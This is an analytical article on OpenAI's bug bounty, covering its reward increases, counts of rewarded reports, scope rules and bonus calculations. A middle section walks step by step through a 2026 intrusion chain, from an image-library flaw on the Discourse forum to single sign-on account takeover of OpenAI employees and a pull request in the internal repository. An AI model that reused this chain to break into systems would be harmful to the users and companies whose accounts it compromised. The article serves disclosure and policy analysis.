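On March 26, 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". As in 2023, it did not explain in its announcement what would make a finding exceptional.

The usual range of $200 to $6,500 apparently stayed the same. When OpenAI later gave an example of how its rewards had grown, it listed the old reward for taking over a ChatGPT account as $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

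OpenAI also introduced temporary bonuses for reports in certain categories. It put the conditions and deadlines on its Bugcrowd page, but its announcement did not name the categories. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reported that the first promotion covered one category of bug and ended on April 30, but did not name the category either. It is therefore unclear whether any of the bonuses were for flaws specific to AI.

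That day OpenAI also offered research grants for work on problems specific to AI. Unlike a bounty, a grant pays someone to study a problem even if they never find a flaw in OpenAI's products. OpenAI invited proposals on preventing models from exposing private training data and on protecting agents from attack. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications in two years.

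### From 209 rewarded reports to 409

OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions between the bounty's opening and the end of March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later, the total was 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. If the two outlets counted the same thing, OpenAI rewarded about nine reports a month in the first two years and almost 17 a month in the third.

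The higher maximum reward may have contributed to this increase, but OpenAI also launched new products that year, which gave researchers more to test. Wang and colleagues likewise could not clearly attribute the overall increase in bugs at Google to its 2024 raise in rewards.

Very few researchers can have earned anything close to the new maximum. Quinn reported an average reward of $590.95 for the three months before the safety bounty opened in March 2026, so OpenAI almost certainly did not pay a $100,000 reward in that period. Even if all the other rewards had been the $200 minimum, OpenAI would have had to reward more than 250 reports in those three months for the average to be that low, but it rewarded only about 200 in the whole year.

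### The forum outside the scope

In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron attacked OpenAI's user forum, which runs on servers operated by Discourse, a company that makes forum software. People can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts.

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how they got from the forum to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours:

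1. On July 23 they noticed that Discourse used libheif, a software library for reading images, to process some of the photos that users uploaded. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect Discourse's copy, and it found that some security fixes were missing. A malicious image could therefore write data outside the memory set aside for it.
2. Early on July 25 they used this flaw to run their own code on the forum's server and gain administrator access.
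3. They then exploited a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one account on several sites. Someone who controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there.
4. They took over several OpenAI employees' accounts. Through one employee's Codex, they opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in OpenAI's main internal repository.

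The researchers wrote that they used a harmless pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. An attacker could have gone much further, because people also connect ChatGPT and Codex to services such as Slack and email.

OpenAI fixed its side of the problem that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later. On September 1, OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In a comment that rootxharsh and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the award was for "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

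This may explain why OpenAI paid $6,500 for a route to its internal code. That was the top of its usual range, but its maximum was $100,000. If OpenAI considered only the sign-on mistake, it was judging a flaw that only someone who already controlled the forum could use. A reviewer who considered the whole attack would probably have rated the report much higher. The scope rule can therefore reduce a reward even when part of the report is eligible.

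The researchers may also have broken the bounty's rules. A copy from before the 2025 raise required them to test only systems in scope and, unless OpenAI authorized otherwise, to use only their own accounts. If both rules were still in force, the researchers broke them by attacking the forum and then, hours after filing their first report, taking over employees' accounts. OpenAI paid them anyway, but other researchers may not be treated the same way, because its safe harbor covers only research that follows the rules.

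### Who should pay for flaws in outside software?

OpenAI has good reasons to exclude software it doesn't own. It can't give permission to break into another company's servers, and it can't fix Discourse's code. Discourse also accepts reports through its own HackerOne program, where the researchers reported the image flaw.

If companies paid for such flaws, a researcher could also collect a reward for the same flaw from every company that used the library, even though one correction to it might solve the problem for all of them. The researchers say they have since traced libheif to Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise, among others.

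However, attackers will use the easiest way in, even if it runs through another company's systems. OpenAI had connected the forum to its own accounts, so someone who broke into Discourse could then break into OpenAI. The rule against testing the forum discouraged honest researchers from checking whether this would work, without stopping attackers from trying it.

Such a connection is also hard to test without breaking the rule. The researchers suspected that the forum could lead to other OpenAI services, but they needed control of a connected site to find out. They could have installed and attacked their own copy of Discourse, but it would not have been connected to OpenAI's login. OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for a report of a suspicion alone.

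The objection is therefore much more convincing for the login connection than for Discourse's software. OpenAI controls its login system and fixed it within a day. It could set up a test site with the same kind of login and let researchers act as if they had already taken over the site. They could then look for similar mistakes without attacking Discourse or using an employee's account.

OpenAI already accepts some reports that involve outside companies, such as leaks of its confidential information through Trello. But a researcher can find such leaks without breaking into Trello, while the Hacktron researchers had to take over the forum's server.

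### The $5,000 reward for Parameter Labs

Punto Informatico gives another example of OpenAI's low rewards. OpenAI paid researchers at Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a flaw that made it possible to read private chats. Meta had paid Sandeep Hodkasia twice as much for the main flaw in a fairly similar case, the Meta AI bug of 2024.

The comparison has limits, because Punto Informatico does not describe the conditions under which the flaw worked, and a flaw that exposes any user's chats is much worse than one that works only under unusual conditions. But the same article gives a flaw that lets someone read users' messages as an example of an exceptional finding, worth up to $100,000. Parameter Labs received a twentieth of that, so OpenAI evidently did not rate its finding near the top of the scale.

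### The rules of November 2, 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for serious but not exceptional flaws, which it had apparently left unchanged in 2025. It now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. The maximum base reward for exceptional critical findings remained $100,000.

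| Rules from | Maximum for an ordinary critical flaw | Maximum for an exceptional finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $6,500 | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | $6,500 (apparently) | $100,000 |
| November 2026 | $30,000 before bonuses | $100,000 before bonuses |

OpenAI multiplies the base reward by up to three bonuses, for the quality of the report, the researcher's record with the program, and work on OpenAI's current priorities, such as newly launched features.

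Punto Informatico explains OpenAI's example of an exceptional flaw in a new ChatGPT feature. The factor for a new feature is 1.30, and the factor for a high-quality report is 1.15. The researcher in the example also has the loyalty level "31337", a hacker spelling of "elite". Punto Informatico does not give the factor for that level, but it must be 1.15 to produce the published total:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

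Clubic reports a second example, in which OpenAI's reward for a flaw that takes over a ChatGPT account after one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. This supports the calculation, since multiplying $30,000 by the same three factors gives $51,577.50. Both totals are illustrations, not rewards OpenAI has paid.

A newcomer without a loyalty bonus would receive $149,500 for the exceptional flaw, $22,425 less than the researcher in the example. The loyalty program has five levels, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. The bonuses give experienced researchers a reason to keep testing OpenAI's products, but they do less to attract newcomers, who found some of the extra high-value bugs after Google raised its rewards.

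OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra to people who test new features, whereas Anthropic pays less for flaws in a preview product during its first month. OpenAI's approach may cost more, but it encourages researchers to look for flaws before many people depend on the feature.

The quality bonus, which adds $4,500 to a $30,000 reward, is for a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. Clubic points out that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because unreliable reports, including ones written with AI, had become such a problem. OpenAI did not explicitly present its bonus as a response to that problem. The bonus also does not stop people from sending bad reports, whereas Anthropic can close reports that lack a working demonstration.

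OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. It also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days if the new ranges would have given the researcher more, counting both base and loyalty rewards. The Hacktron researchers had received their $6,500 two months before the announcement, so they missed the cutoff by about a month.

Outside researchers also compete with OpenAI's own engineers, who use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes in an effort called the Defense Factory. The day it raised the rewards, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff for a "security sprint" using its models. If this work removes the easier flaws, outsiders will need to find harder ones to earn a reward, and higher payments would help make the extra effort worthwhile.

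### The model exclusions that remain

The press reports on the November rules describe new reward amounts and bonuses but mention no change in which model problems qualify. The copy of the rules from before the March 2025 raise still excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations, as in 2023, with the same exception for problems that affect security.

The evidence since then is less direct. It is strongest for jailbreaks, which Chema Alonso described in July 2026 as still excluded from OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty.

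The bounty probably also still excludes hallucinations. The policy on CVE numbers that OpenAI published in November 2025 excludes them, but the bounty's rules could differ.

There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI has kept the exclusion for code that runs inside ChatGPT's sandbox, but it probably has, because the sandbox is meant to run code. It is also uncertain whether the exception for security impact still has its 2023 wording. In March 2026 OpenAI directed reports of access beyond a user's permissions to the security bounty, which suggests that the bounty still covers attacks that use a model to gain such access.

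That exception now makes a bigger difference to what a researcher can earn. Before November, the security bounty apparently paid up to $6,500 for a critical prompt injection that OpenAI did not consider exceptional, while the safety bounty's maximum was $7,500. The safety bounty's maximum has not changed, but the security bounty now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for the same flaw in a core product, if OpenAI accepts it as a security vulnerability.
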